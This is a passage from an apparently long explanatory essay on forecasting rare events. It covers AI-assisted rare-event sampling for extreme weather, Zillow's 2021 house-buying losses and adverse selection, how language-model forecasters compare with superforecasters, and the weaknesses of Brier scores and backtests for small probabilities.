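If the problem is missing examples, an obvious remedy is to add them. Giving rare cases more weight in training does not work for gray swans, because the training data contain none. The examples have to come from simulations. A physics-based model can produce storms and heatwaves beyond the historical record, but they are as rare in the simulation as in nature. A researcher would have to simulate about 10,000 summers to get one heatwave of a kind that occurs once in 10,000 years.

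Rare-event sampling shortens the wait by spending computer time on the simulations that are heading for an extreme. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use an AI model to pick them out. Their test case was a week of extreme heat in early August, over France or the American Midwest:

1. They trained a fast AI emulator (a cheap imitation of a slower model) on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model.
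2. They started 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July with tiny differences between them.
3. Every five days they paused, and the emulator made 100 quick forecasts from the current state of each simulation. The average forecast temperature for the target week became that simulation's score.
4. They copied simulations with high scores and stopped those with low scores, keeping the total at 400. The first three rounds involved no selection, so that the simulations had time to drift apart.
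5. They disturbed the copies very slightly. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the copies soon went separate ways, and some became hotter than the original would have been.
6. They gave every simulation a weight to correct for the copying.

The weights prevent the copying from inflating the probabilities. If the method makes 10 copies of each of 4 promising simulations, each copy counts as a tenth of a simulation. If 20 of the 40 copies end in a heatwave, they count as 2 simulations out of 400, which gives a probability of 0.5%.

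To check the method, the researchers also ran PlaSim 50,000 times without any selection, which was possible only because the model needs so little computing power. With 400 simulations, the method correctly estimated how often heatwaves occur, up to those expected once in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary simulations gave reliable estimates only for heatwaves expected up to about once in 50 years. For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the method produced examples with less than a hundredth of the usual computation, but estimating their probability over France took closer to a tenth.

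The emulator could not have done this alone. When the researchers ran it 50,000 times by itself, it gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. In the combined method, it only ranks the simulations by how promising they look, and the physics-based model produces the heatwave. A model that extrapolates badly can apparently still help find extremes.

Lancelin and colleagues do not settle whether PlaSim's rarest heatwaves resemble those of the real atmosphere. They also used a constant climate and have not yet applied the method to cyclones.

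In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) generate extreme storms more directly. They start from a real storm and use a weather model, part physics and part neural network, to calculate which small changes to the initial weather would make the storm worse. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated Hurricane Fiona of 2022 turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, instead of going north to Canada as the real Fiona did. Its central pressure was 919 hectopascals, compared with Sandy's 940. The method does not estimate the probability of such a storm. None of 1,000 simulations with random changes of similar size came close to it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, which is a serious drawback if the storms are meant to train another model on Category 5 winds.

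The last step would be to add these artificial extremes to an AI weather model's training data and test whether its forecasts improve. Sun and colleagues and Lancelin and colleagues both propose this, but neither paper reports a trial. Sun and colleagues also warn that nobody has yet worked out how to insert an artificial cyclone into a realistic global atmospheric state without causing unphysical forecasts.

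A press release carried by Smart Cities Dive in April 2026 gives a much-simplified version of the idea. In it, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics claims that "as few as five cases" of simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans. The release cites no study for this figure, which does not appear in the article by Sun and colleagues that the release promotes. The closest published evidence is the comparison between ocean basins, which used real storms, and far more than five. The models trained without North Atlantic examples still had about 91% of the strong storms to learn from, and those trained without Western Pacific examples had about half.

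## Zillow's house-price forecasts in 2021

A forecast of a house's sale price takes months to check, so a company that buys houses based on such forecasts may own thousands before it learns that the forecasts were wrong. This happened to Zillow, an American property website, in 2021. That November, it announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its business of buying and reselling homes, because it had paid more for its homes than it expected to get back.

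Zillow's executives said that their price forecasts had failed, and people usually blame the pandemic. Investors who are suing the company allege that managers deliberately raised offers above what the algorithm recommended. Another problem, suggested by research on similar companies, is that owners are most eager to accept an automated offer when it is too high.

### From forecast to purchase

Zillow began buying homes in 2018, following the start-ups Opendoor and Offerpad. The industry calls such companies iBuyers. When an owner asked for an offer online, Zillow forecast the home's sale price three to six months later and based a cash offer on that forecast. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home, made light repairs and put it back on the market.

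Zillow had little margin for error. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said on the earnings call of 2 November 2021 that the company had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even (Zillow, 2021). It wanted to earn money by providing a service, not by betting on house prices.

According to BloombergQuint, Zillow at first had local estate agents suggest a price, compared it with the algorithm's, and then had a team in Seattle vet the offer. In February 2021 the company began using its Zestimate, the automated valuation shown on its website, as an initial offer in some markets. Investors allege that this removed the pricing expert from the process, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022).

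### A boom that slowed down

When the pandemic began, Zillow stopped buying homes for five months. Both Zillow and the property data company CoreLogic forecast that prices would fall, but prices went on a record run instead (Fortune, 2021). Buyers also began to value space and location in unusual ways, and a data analyst at another property company said this was extremely hard for a machine-learning model to incorporate (Views by the Bay, 2021, quoting *The Wall Street Journal*).

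The pandemic caused a distribution shift for forecasting models. It was a common cause of soaring prices, changed tastes, and shortages of building labour and materials, and sales from before 2020 contained little information about how these would combine.

In the first half of 2021, Zillow's forecasts lagged behind the market. This was profitable at first, because homes sold for more than Zillow had expected when it bought them. In the second quarter, it made 5.76% per home. Allen Parker, the finance chief, said the company had decided to speed up its purchases after a good first quarter. Prices then rose much more slowly, and it turned out that Zillow had paid too much for the homes it had just bought. For the fourth quarter, Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% per home before interest.

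Zillow could lose money even while prices were rising, if they rose more slowly than it had forecast. Suppose, hypothetically, that prices have been rising by 1.5% a month and a company expects this to continue for the four months until resale, a total rise of 6.1%. If growth slows to 0.3% a month, prices rise by only 1.2%, and the company's forecast price is 4.9% too high. In October 2021, three weeks before the closure, Zillow was still publicly forecasting an 11.7% rise over the next 12 months (Lambert, 2021, *Where Zillow says home prices are headed in 2022*).

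### Thousands of purchases before the results

Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021, more than in any earlier quarter, according to Fortune (2021). In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so at least 6,648 of the homes it bought that quarter were still unsold when it ended. Zillow's financial filing *Exhibit 99.2* (2021) shows that the value of its inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later.

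Buying so many homes did little to protect Zillow against the error. If a model is typically off by 5% and its errors on 10,000 similarly priced homes are independent, they nearly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about 0.05%. But if the model overestimates price growth everywhere and so predicts a price 5% too high for every home, the total is 5% too high no matter how many homes the company buys.

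Zillow also bought homes faster than it could renovate them, because it had overestimated how quickly it could add capacity and renovation workers were scarce. Homes waited longer for repairs and resale, which raised holding costs and gave prices more time to depart from the forecast. This backlog most resembles a cascade, although most of the damage came from one shared error that directly affected thousands of purchases.

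On 17 October, news broke that Zillow had stopped making new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). In its results of 2 November, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and said it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. It also announced that it would cut about 25% of its staff. The write-down was about 7.5% of the homes' cost, though the calculation included expected selling costs.

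The further losses were mostly on homes that Zillow had not yet bought. It held about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy 8,200 more, according to RISMedia (2021), which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. Managers could stop new offers in a day, but they still had to honour offers that owners had accepted. Zillow had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, so it could take time over its sales, and its lenders did not force it to sell.

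### Adverse selection

A company whose pricing model has no overall bias can still lose money if the people it trades with know more than it does. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the deals that go through are disproportionately bad for the company.

Suppose a company offers homeowners its model's valuations, which are correct on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. Owners know exactly what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that, so the company buys only from the half whose homes the model has overvalued. The errors in that half average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the company overpays by about 4% on average, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home. A test of the model on all homes would show no bias, because the undervalued homes the company fails to buy would offset the overvalued ones it buys.

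Owners don't know exactly what their homes are worth. If their estimates are independent of the model's and just as uncertain, the average overpayment falls to about 2.8%. The overpayment shrinks as owners know less, but it disappears only if they have no information that the model lacks.

Offering less doesn't eliminate the overpayment. If owners know exactly what their homes are worth and the company cuts every offer to 6.4% below the model's valuation, only 10% of them accept. Those are the owners whose homes the model has overvalued most, so the company still overpays by an average of 2.4%. Barton said on the call that about 10% of serious sellers had accepted Zillow's offers, but this doesn't show how accurate the offers were.

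The business can work because some owners will accept a lower price for a quick sale. If they will accept 4% below the true value and the company lowers its offers by 4%, half of them accept and the company pays almost exactly what the homes are worth. It can then try to profit from fees.

An error shared by all the valuations makes things worse because it also changes how many owners accept. In the table, the standard deviation is still 5%, and owners again accept any offer above the true value.

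| Shared error in the valuations | Share of owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 16% | 2.6% |
| None | 50% | 4.0% |
| 5% too high | 84% | 6.4% |

A model whose valuations are 5% too low for half the year and 5% too high for the other half is right on average. But if the company receives the same number of requests in each half, it makes 84% of its purchases while the valuations are too high, and it overpays by an average of 5.8%. Purchases rise fastest when the company is overpaying most, and a manager with a volume target could easily mistake this for success.

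### Evidence from other home buyers

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) covers iBuyers' transactions from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. The companies bought homes for about 3.6% less than other buyers paid for similar ones, and resold them for about 5% more than they paid. About half the homes sold within three months.

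The companies behaved as if they feared adverse selection. A simple formula based on recorded features, such as size and age, explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of their deals, compared with 68% for other sales. The remaining variation depends partly on things that a remote valuation misses, such as the view or a neighbour's neglected house. The companies avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to value by formula, and they earned their lowest returns on the hard-to-value homes they did buy.

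The researchers then built a mathematical model of the housing market and fitted it to these data. In the model, iBuyers have about 5% of the market. If they can no longer tell good homes from bad ones, their share falls to just above 1%. If they take 90 days to complete a purchase, it falls to zero, because they no longer offer sellers a fast sale.

A very fast market also hurts iBuyers. When an ordinary sale takes about 30 days, owners of good homes have little reason to accept a discount for speed. In such a market, about 80% of the homes that iBuyers judge sound and buy turn out to have hidden problems. The 2021 market was this fast. In June, half of all homes for sale found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year before. Buchak and colleagues conclude that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes in 2021, but Zillow bought many more.

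The researchers added this account of Zillow in a July 2022 revision, so it explains the loss only after the fact. Their estimates suggest that hidden defects alone could not have caused a loss of 5% to 7%. In the fitted model, a defect that the company misses costs it only $1,490 on average. Zillow's homes sold for an average of about $387,000 in the third quarter of 2021, so even if every home had such a defect, the cost would have been about 0.4% of the price. Valuation errors were probably much larger in 2021 than in the calmer years the researchers studied. Still, adverse selection seems more likely to have steadily reduced already thin margins than to have turned a gain of nearly 6% into a loss of about the same size in two quarters.

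### Was it a black swan?

Barton said on the call that Zillow could blame black swan events, adjust its models and carry on, but that it would be naive to assume such disruptions would not happen again. Zillow had tested its plan on historical data and in simulations, but its forecasts had still been too high at some times and too low at others, by much more than it had modelled as possible.

The pandemic was a plausible excuse for poor forecasts in the spring of 2020, but by the summer of 2021 it was more than a year old. The timing and size of a slowdown were uncertain, but it was foreseeable that one might follow a record rise in prices, especially in a country whose housing market had crashed little more than a decade earlier.

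Zillow's own record was too short to estimate such risks well. In an article in the AI Incident Database, an estate agent and analyst in Phoenix says that the approach worked for three years. By the middle of 2021, Zillow Offers had operated for about 13 quarters. Even if those quarters were independent and none had brought a large forecasting loss, the record would be compatible with a chance of such a loss as high as one in five per quarter.

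Barton also said that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, but he thought it could not solve the need for capital. The business would make consistent profits only at a much larger scale, and he did not want to repeat its forecasting errors with 10 or 20 times as many homes.

### The allegation that managers raised the bids

According to the investors' complaint, hosted by their law firm Kessler Topaz (2026), Zillow's managers decided in 2021 that the pricing model was setting offers too low and causing the company to miss its purchase targets. Zillow had wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind its competitors. The investors say it responded with a programme called Project Ketchup, which raised the algorithm's prices by adding "overlays". Midpage, a legal research service, puts the alleged overlays at 4% to 8%. The investors also allege that Zillow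 cut the scope of renovations and paid contractors less, so some refused the work and the backlog grew.

Zillow's return per home dropped by 10.8 to 12.8 percentage points between the second quarter and the forecast for the fourth. If the allegation is true, an overlay of 4% to 8% would account for roughly a third to three quarters of that drop.

Even if the allegation is true, the model may still have been partly at fault. Managers would have had less reason to raise the offers if the forecasts had kept up with the market. Part of an overlay added in the spring may have been a sensible correction that led Zillow to overpay once price growth slowed. Parker's statement on the call that Zillow's forecasts had not kept up with prices fits this explanation. He seems to have started to say "our models" before changing it to "forecasting process", a phrase that could include human adjustments.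 Separating the two causes would require the algorithm's original valuation of each home, the offer and the resale price.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In 2022 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and in 2024 he let the investors sue as a group. Real Estate News (2026) reported that Zillow asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the 2024 decision. The petition concerns whether Zillow's optimistic public statements misled investors and affected the share price, not why it overpaid. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

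### Competitors and the later market

Opendoor faced the same national market as Zillow and bought even more homes. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 15,181, up 79% from the previous quarter, and sold just under 6,000, according to RISMedia (2021). Zillow's purchases grew by 154% in the same quarter. Opendoor reported sharply higher revenue and expected similar growth to continue, but warned that the market was cooling. It did not retreat as Zillow did, which suggests that the pandemic had not simply made house prices impossible to forecast.

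The comparison with Opendoor is weaker than it looks, because Opendoor had not yet sold most of the homes it bought that summer, and the number of purchases does not show whether it overpaid. Buchak and colleagues, citing press reports, write that other iBuyers appeared to cut their purchases in late 2021, while Zillow did not. Opendoor's third-quarter figures show no such cut, although it may have bought fewer homes later in the year.

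In an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, who co-wrote the iBuyer study, puts Zillow's total losses from home buying at nearly $900 million. Redfin, another property website, closed its own home-buying programme in 2022. Opendoor continued, but Piskorski reports that its net losses have generally been between 5% and 15% of revenue. He adds that such companies are still in a growth phase and that Amazon also took a long time to become profitable.

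Better algorithms might help iBuyers less than expected. Piskorski writes that a valuation error of just above 5% can attract enough owners of overvalued homes to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. But in his and his colleagues' mathematical model, even perfect technology would give iBuyers only about 20% of sales, because a home they own stands empty until it sells. Instant buying works best for newer, standardised homes in places where houses already sell quickly, and owners there need it least.

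## Language models as forecasters of rare events

Weather models and Zillow's pricing model each forecast one kind of quantity from many records of it. A language model can give a probability for almost any question someone can write down, such as whether a ceasefire will hold, even when no dataset of comparable cases exists. In 2026 the best systems built on language models matched expert human forecasters on some public tests. But the scores in those tests hardly change when a forecaster gets the probability of a very unlikely event wrong by a factor of a hundred, so they are weak evidence of how well these systems forecast rare events.

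### From a question to a probability

A language model without access to the news answers from its training data, which end at a cutoff date. Forecasting systems therefore add current information and some simple statistics. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one that they built at the investment firm Bridgewater:

1. Ten copies of a language model receive the same yes-or-no question.
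2. Each copy searches for news, reads the results and chooses its next search accordingly.
3. Each copy writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. The answers differ, partly because the copies find different articles and partly because language models generate text with some randomness.
4. Another language model, the supervisor, compares the ten lines of reasoning and looks up facts on which they disagree. If it reports high confidence in a correction, its probability becomes the forecast. Otherwise the system takes the average of the ten.
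5. A formula called Platt scaling moves the result away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%.

On 498 past questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.118 (lower is better), the average of ten runs scored 0.114, and the complete system scored 0.108. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111. Search made a much bigger difference on 64 questions still open when the system answered them. The system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

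Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that more news made language models' forecasts worse in some subjects, because the models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events or did not keep to the question's definition of a term.

### Results against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores forecasts on questions whose answers are not yet known. Half of the comparison uses "market" questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half uses "dataset" questions that software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

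In October 2025 superforecasters were still clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best language model, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

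This result does not establish that the systems were as accurate as superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%, so superforecasters may well have been somewhat more accurate than those systems.

The human forecasts date from 2024 and concern different questions from the AI forecasts, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, complains in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that stays the same. The company has a commercial interest, but the institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

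Many of these systems are also given the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price that came with the question, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecaster median didn't reliably beat it either. Still, combining an AI forecast with the price can be more accurate than using the price alone. On a harder set of questions from busy markets, Alur and colleagues report scores of 0.126 for their system, 0.111 for the market and 0.106 for a weighted average of the two, where lower is better.

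Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with people on live questions. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters beat a team of the best bots in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In three of those quarters, the lead was unlikely to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its best human forecasters by mid-2027.

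On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants took part, but they did not necessarily include the world's best forecasters, the questions covered only four months, and a single win is partly luck. The result is stronger evidence that good AI forecasting has become cheap than that AI is better than the best people.

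### Small probabilities barely affect the score

Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p), so the penalty for the error is (p − q)². The table compares this penalty with the one under the logarithmic score, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

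| True probability | Forecast | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

Giving a one-in-100 event a one-in-10,000 chance worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by about 0.0001. This penalty is about a hundredth of the penalty for giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads. It is also about a sixteenth of the penalty for giving the same rare event a 5% chance, although 5% is wrong by a factor of 5 rather than 100. The Brier score gap that once separated superforecasters from the best language models was 0.017, about 170 times as large, so a forecaster could make this error on every rare event with almost no effect on their ranking.

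The logarithmic score penalises the error more, but it can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about independent events that each have a 1% chance of happening. One says 1% every time and the other says 0.01%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better under either rule.

By the rule of three, it takes about 300 forecasting questions in which no event occurs to reject a probability of 1%, and about 30,000 to support a claim of 0.01%. The questions also have to be comparable and independent, and 300 questions about the same war or financial market don't meet that requirement.

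Calibration figures can hide errors in forecasts of rare events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that its selected language models were better calibrated than market prices on 1,367 events, 76% of them in sport. But the calculation groups forecasts into ranges, and if the lowest range runs from 0% to 10%, forecasts of 0.1% and 9% fall into the same group.

The last steps of a forecasting system make a small probability even harder to interpret. AIA Forecaster's version of Platt scaling multiplies a forecast's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by √3, or about 1.73. This changes the log odds of a 1% forecast from −4.60 to −7.96, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.035%, or roughly one in 2,900. Alur and colleagues show that the correction improves the average score mainly through forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, so the improvement is not evidence that the correction is right at 1%.

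Many developers of Metaculus bots set a minimum and maximum probability for their bots' forecasts. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 47% of the top 15 winners did this, compared with 29% of the lower half of the winners, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. They probably do it because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. Such mistakes can come from ordinary software faults as well as from the language model. One developer lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in units. A limit is sensible protection, but a bot with a minimum of 1% gives the same forecast for a one-in-100 event and a one-in-a-million event.

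### What is known about the tail

There is little direct evidence on how well language models are calibrated near 1%, but there is better evidence for market prices. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses $273.6 million of bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket, at an average price of 1.17 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the event happens. The events happened about 0.23 percentage points less often than the prices implied. That is a small error in probability, and it raised the Brier score by about 0.000005, but at such low prices it cost buyers about a fifth of their money.

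Broader tests are little help in judging how well models forecast rare events, because the answers to most of their questions are far more evenly split between yes and no. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions without search. On questions that closed after June 2025, a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" answers had a Brier score of 0.216 (lower is better), which means that the more common answer was right about 68% of the time. Four Claude models did modestly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, and newer versions did no better than older ones. If every event had a 1% chance of happening, the constant forecast would have scored 0.0099, so a forecaster could have scored very well without being able to tell which events would happen.

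The closest evidence on extremes comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which Merrill, Lee and Karger asked up to 30 language models to continue series of numbers. Each model gave five values that the outcome should fall below with a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance, respectively. The researchers scored the whole range with the continuous ranked probability score, a kind of score that weather researchers also use for ensemble forecasts.

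In simulated epidemics, the models received 60 steps of data showing accelerating growth in cases, after which a public-health intervention brought cases down. Models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear before the same kind of reversal, the correlation was +0.61, so the reversal alone does not explain why more capable models did worse in the epidemic simulations.

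The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and raised their 90th-percentile forecasts with it, but left their 10th-percentile forecasts unchanged. Their forecasts still allowed for a fall, but also for growth so extreme that the upper end of the range was far too high. In a test on Brazilian inflation from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

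Given house prices up to December 2005, the more capable models also made worse forecasts for American cities three years ahead, much as Zillow's forecasts went wrong when a boom slowed. Merrill and colleagues chose the housing, inflation and COVID-19 data because a growth trend had broken in each, so those tests don't show how often such failures occur. Their measles data are a better guide to that, since they include 1,339 seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, whether severe or mild. The more capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 16 and 20 weeks ahead. Influenza data showed no such reversal, perhaps because flu seasons grow less explosively.

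Most of these tests gave the models only numbers, without context or news search. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for COVID-19, reduced it for measles and made no difference for hyperinflation. A forecasting system with search might do better. Yes-or-no questions would not have revealed the problem, because the more capable models performed better when the researchers converted forecasts from a simulated strategy game into answers about a single threshold.

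Progress in AI has also repeatedly surprised forecasters. In the summer of 2026, human and AI superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems that year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* counts this as one of many forecasts that were too low. A single miss proves nothing, and these forecasts do not count as independent failures, because one underestimate of the pace of AI could explain them all.

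### Answers that leak into old questions

Rare events take a long time to accumulate, so researchers often test forecasters on past questions, a method called backtesting. However, the answer may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it through a search. This leakage inflates scores most on outcomes that surprised people.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes leakage as moving a model's forecast a fraction w of the way from h, the forecast it would have made without the leak, to the outcome y. The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)².

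Suppose a model would give an event a 1% chance without leaked information (h = 1%), and the event happened. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.98. A leak that gives the actual outcome half the weight in the forecast (w = 0.5) raises the forecast to 50.5% and lowers the score to 0.245, an improvement of 0.735. If the event had not happened, the same leak would have improved the score by less than 0.0001. A partial memory of the news can therefore make a model appear to have partly foreseen a shock.

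To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of words), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. When 64 documents included a question's outcome, the average Brier score improved by 0.063. The improvement ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. On the hardest questions, it was smaller than the formula predicts because the model learned the most surprising answers less fully.

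Leakage is also hard to detect. The usual check is whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. But a model also has more information about the world near its cutoff, which helps it forecast even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie applied such a check to five leading models, using only questions that closed after training had ended, and four still failed. With better methods, they found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 and no significant leakage at the cutoffs of the other models, although they could have missed small leaks.

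Search engines can also leak answers. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed information from after the forecast date, and that this changed the average score by less than 1%. A small change in the average doesn't rule out a large effect on a few surprising questions.

Hindsight also affects which questions enter a backtest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Someone who writes questions from later news will find few articles about the company and so will write few questions about its prospects, even though forecasters might have been asked many before the shutdown. Backtests built this way can therefore leave out failures that a test of rare events should include.

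### Questions that nobody asks

Live tournaments avoid leaked answers, but they too contain only questions that somebody thought to ask. One question in the Metaculus Cup of summer 2026 was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. Nobody could have written it before the outbreak began. A forecaster can be excellent at such questions without ever warning of an outbreak that isn't yet in the news.

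ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid part of this problem because software generates them from templates, even on topics that have not yet attracted interest. But they still cover only quantities that somebody already records.

AI systems can write far more forecasting questions than people can. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems already write their own questions and assign probabilities to the outcomes. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, the Hindustan Times reports. At $3 each, forecasts on 10,000 generated questions would cost $30,000.

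This would probably catch some gray swans that busy people overlook. But scoring the answers cannot show what is missing from the list. A fairer test would be to finalize the list of scenarios, wait a year, and count how many of that year's biggest surprises were on it. Shevlane's account does not include such a count.

Another way to forecast rare events is to use conditional questions, which are questions about how likely one event is if another happens. They break a very small probability into larger ones. If a disaster requires three steps, and the first has a 20% chance, the second a 25% chance given the first, and the third a 20% chance given the first two, the disaster's probability is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 1%. The Brier score works reasonably well for probabilities in the range of these individual steps.

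Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After reading scientific and other websites for five minutes, the system cited a chain of requirements that all had to be met and put the probability at 7%, a forecast that nobody can check for years.

Conditional forecasts are slow to check even when the deadlines are short. In the three-step example, the third forecast can be checked only if the first two steps happen, which is 5% of the time. Errors also multiply. If the probability for each step is a fifth too high, the final probability is 73% too high. According to Astral Codex Ten, tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now working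 on a new test, and also uses a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

### The probability of a disaster and its size

Taleb's complaint about calibration also applies to these tournaments, because forecasters answering a yes-or-no question predict only whether an event passes a threshold, not how large it is. This matters little when tails are thin. For example, if losses follow a bell curve centred on zero and have a 1% chance of exceeding some threshold, the average loss beyond that threshold is only about 15% larger than the threshold.

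When losses have fat tails, the same 1% chance of exceeding a threshold can represent very different dangers. Suppose that, once a loss exceeds a threshold K, the chance that it also exceeds a larger amount x is (K/x)^a, where a is the tail exponent. Integrating this chance over all x above K gives the average excess over the threshold, K/(a − 1). The average size of a loss that exceeds K is therefore K + K/(a − 1), or Ka/(a − 1).

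If there is a 1% chance of losing more than $1 billion, and losses above that follow a power law with tail exponent a, the average loss in those cases is $3 billion when a is 1.5, $5 billion when a is 1.25 and $11 billion when a is 1.1. A 1% forecast is correct in all three cases, but an insurer who relied on it alone could set aside far too little.

Asking about several thresholds helps for moderate outcomes and would expose the kind of error that Merrill and colleagues found. ForecastBench planned to add questions about whole ranges of outcomes in autumn 2026. For extreme outcomes, this approach still involves very small probabilities. In the example, the chance of losing more than $10 billion is about 0.03% if a is 1.5 and about 0.06% if a is 1.25. The difference matters a great deal to the insurer, but detecting it would take thousands of comparable cases.

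Defenders of AI forecasting can fairly point out that people have the same limits. Superforecasters built their reputations largely on questions that others chose and that were resolved soon enough to score. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI's forecast of a rare disaster on these grounds but trust a human's. Forecasts of such events, whether from AI or people, need support beyond the forecaster's track record, such as a physical limit on the size of the loss or a simulation of how the disaster could happen.

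AI forecasts may differ from human ones in how often they are wrong on the same questions. Li and colleagues found that the average correlation between the models' errors on individual questions rose from 0.42 on older questions to 0.62 on questions from after the Claude models' training, mainly because those models gave similar, cautious answers. The Claude models all come from one company, so models from different companies may agree less. But customers who buy forecasts from systems built on the same few models could all be unprepared for the same event.

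## How generative models lose rare cases

Forecasting systems that write their own questions and planners who ask a chatbot what could go wrong both rely on a generative model to come up with unusual cases. The model can lose rare cases at four points. The training data may contain a case once or not at all. Companies then train chatbots on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer typical answers. When the model generates text, the software that picks each word may skip the unlikely ones. Finally, a later model may learn from that text and miss whatever it left out.

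### Estimating what the data lack

Statisticians can estimate the combined probability of all the cases missing from a data set without knowing what those cases are. The Good-Turing estimate, which originated with Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953, estimates the probability that the next record will be of a new kind as the share of existing records whose kind appears exactly once.

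We can see why by removing one record from the data set and treating it as if it had just arrived. It counts as new if no other record is of the same kind. If we repeat this for every record, the share that count as new equals the share whose kind appears exactly once in the data set.

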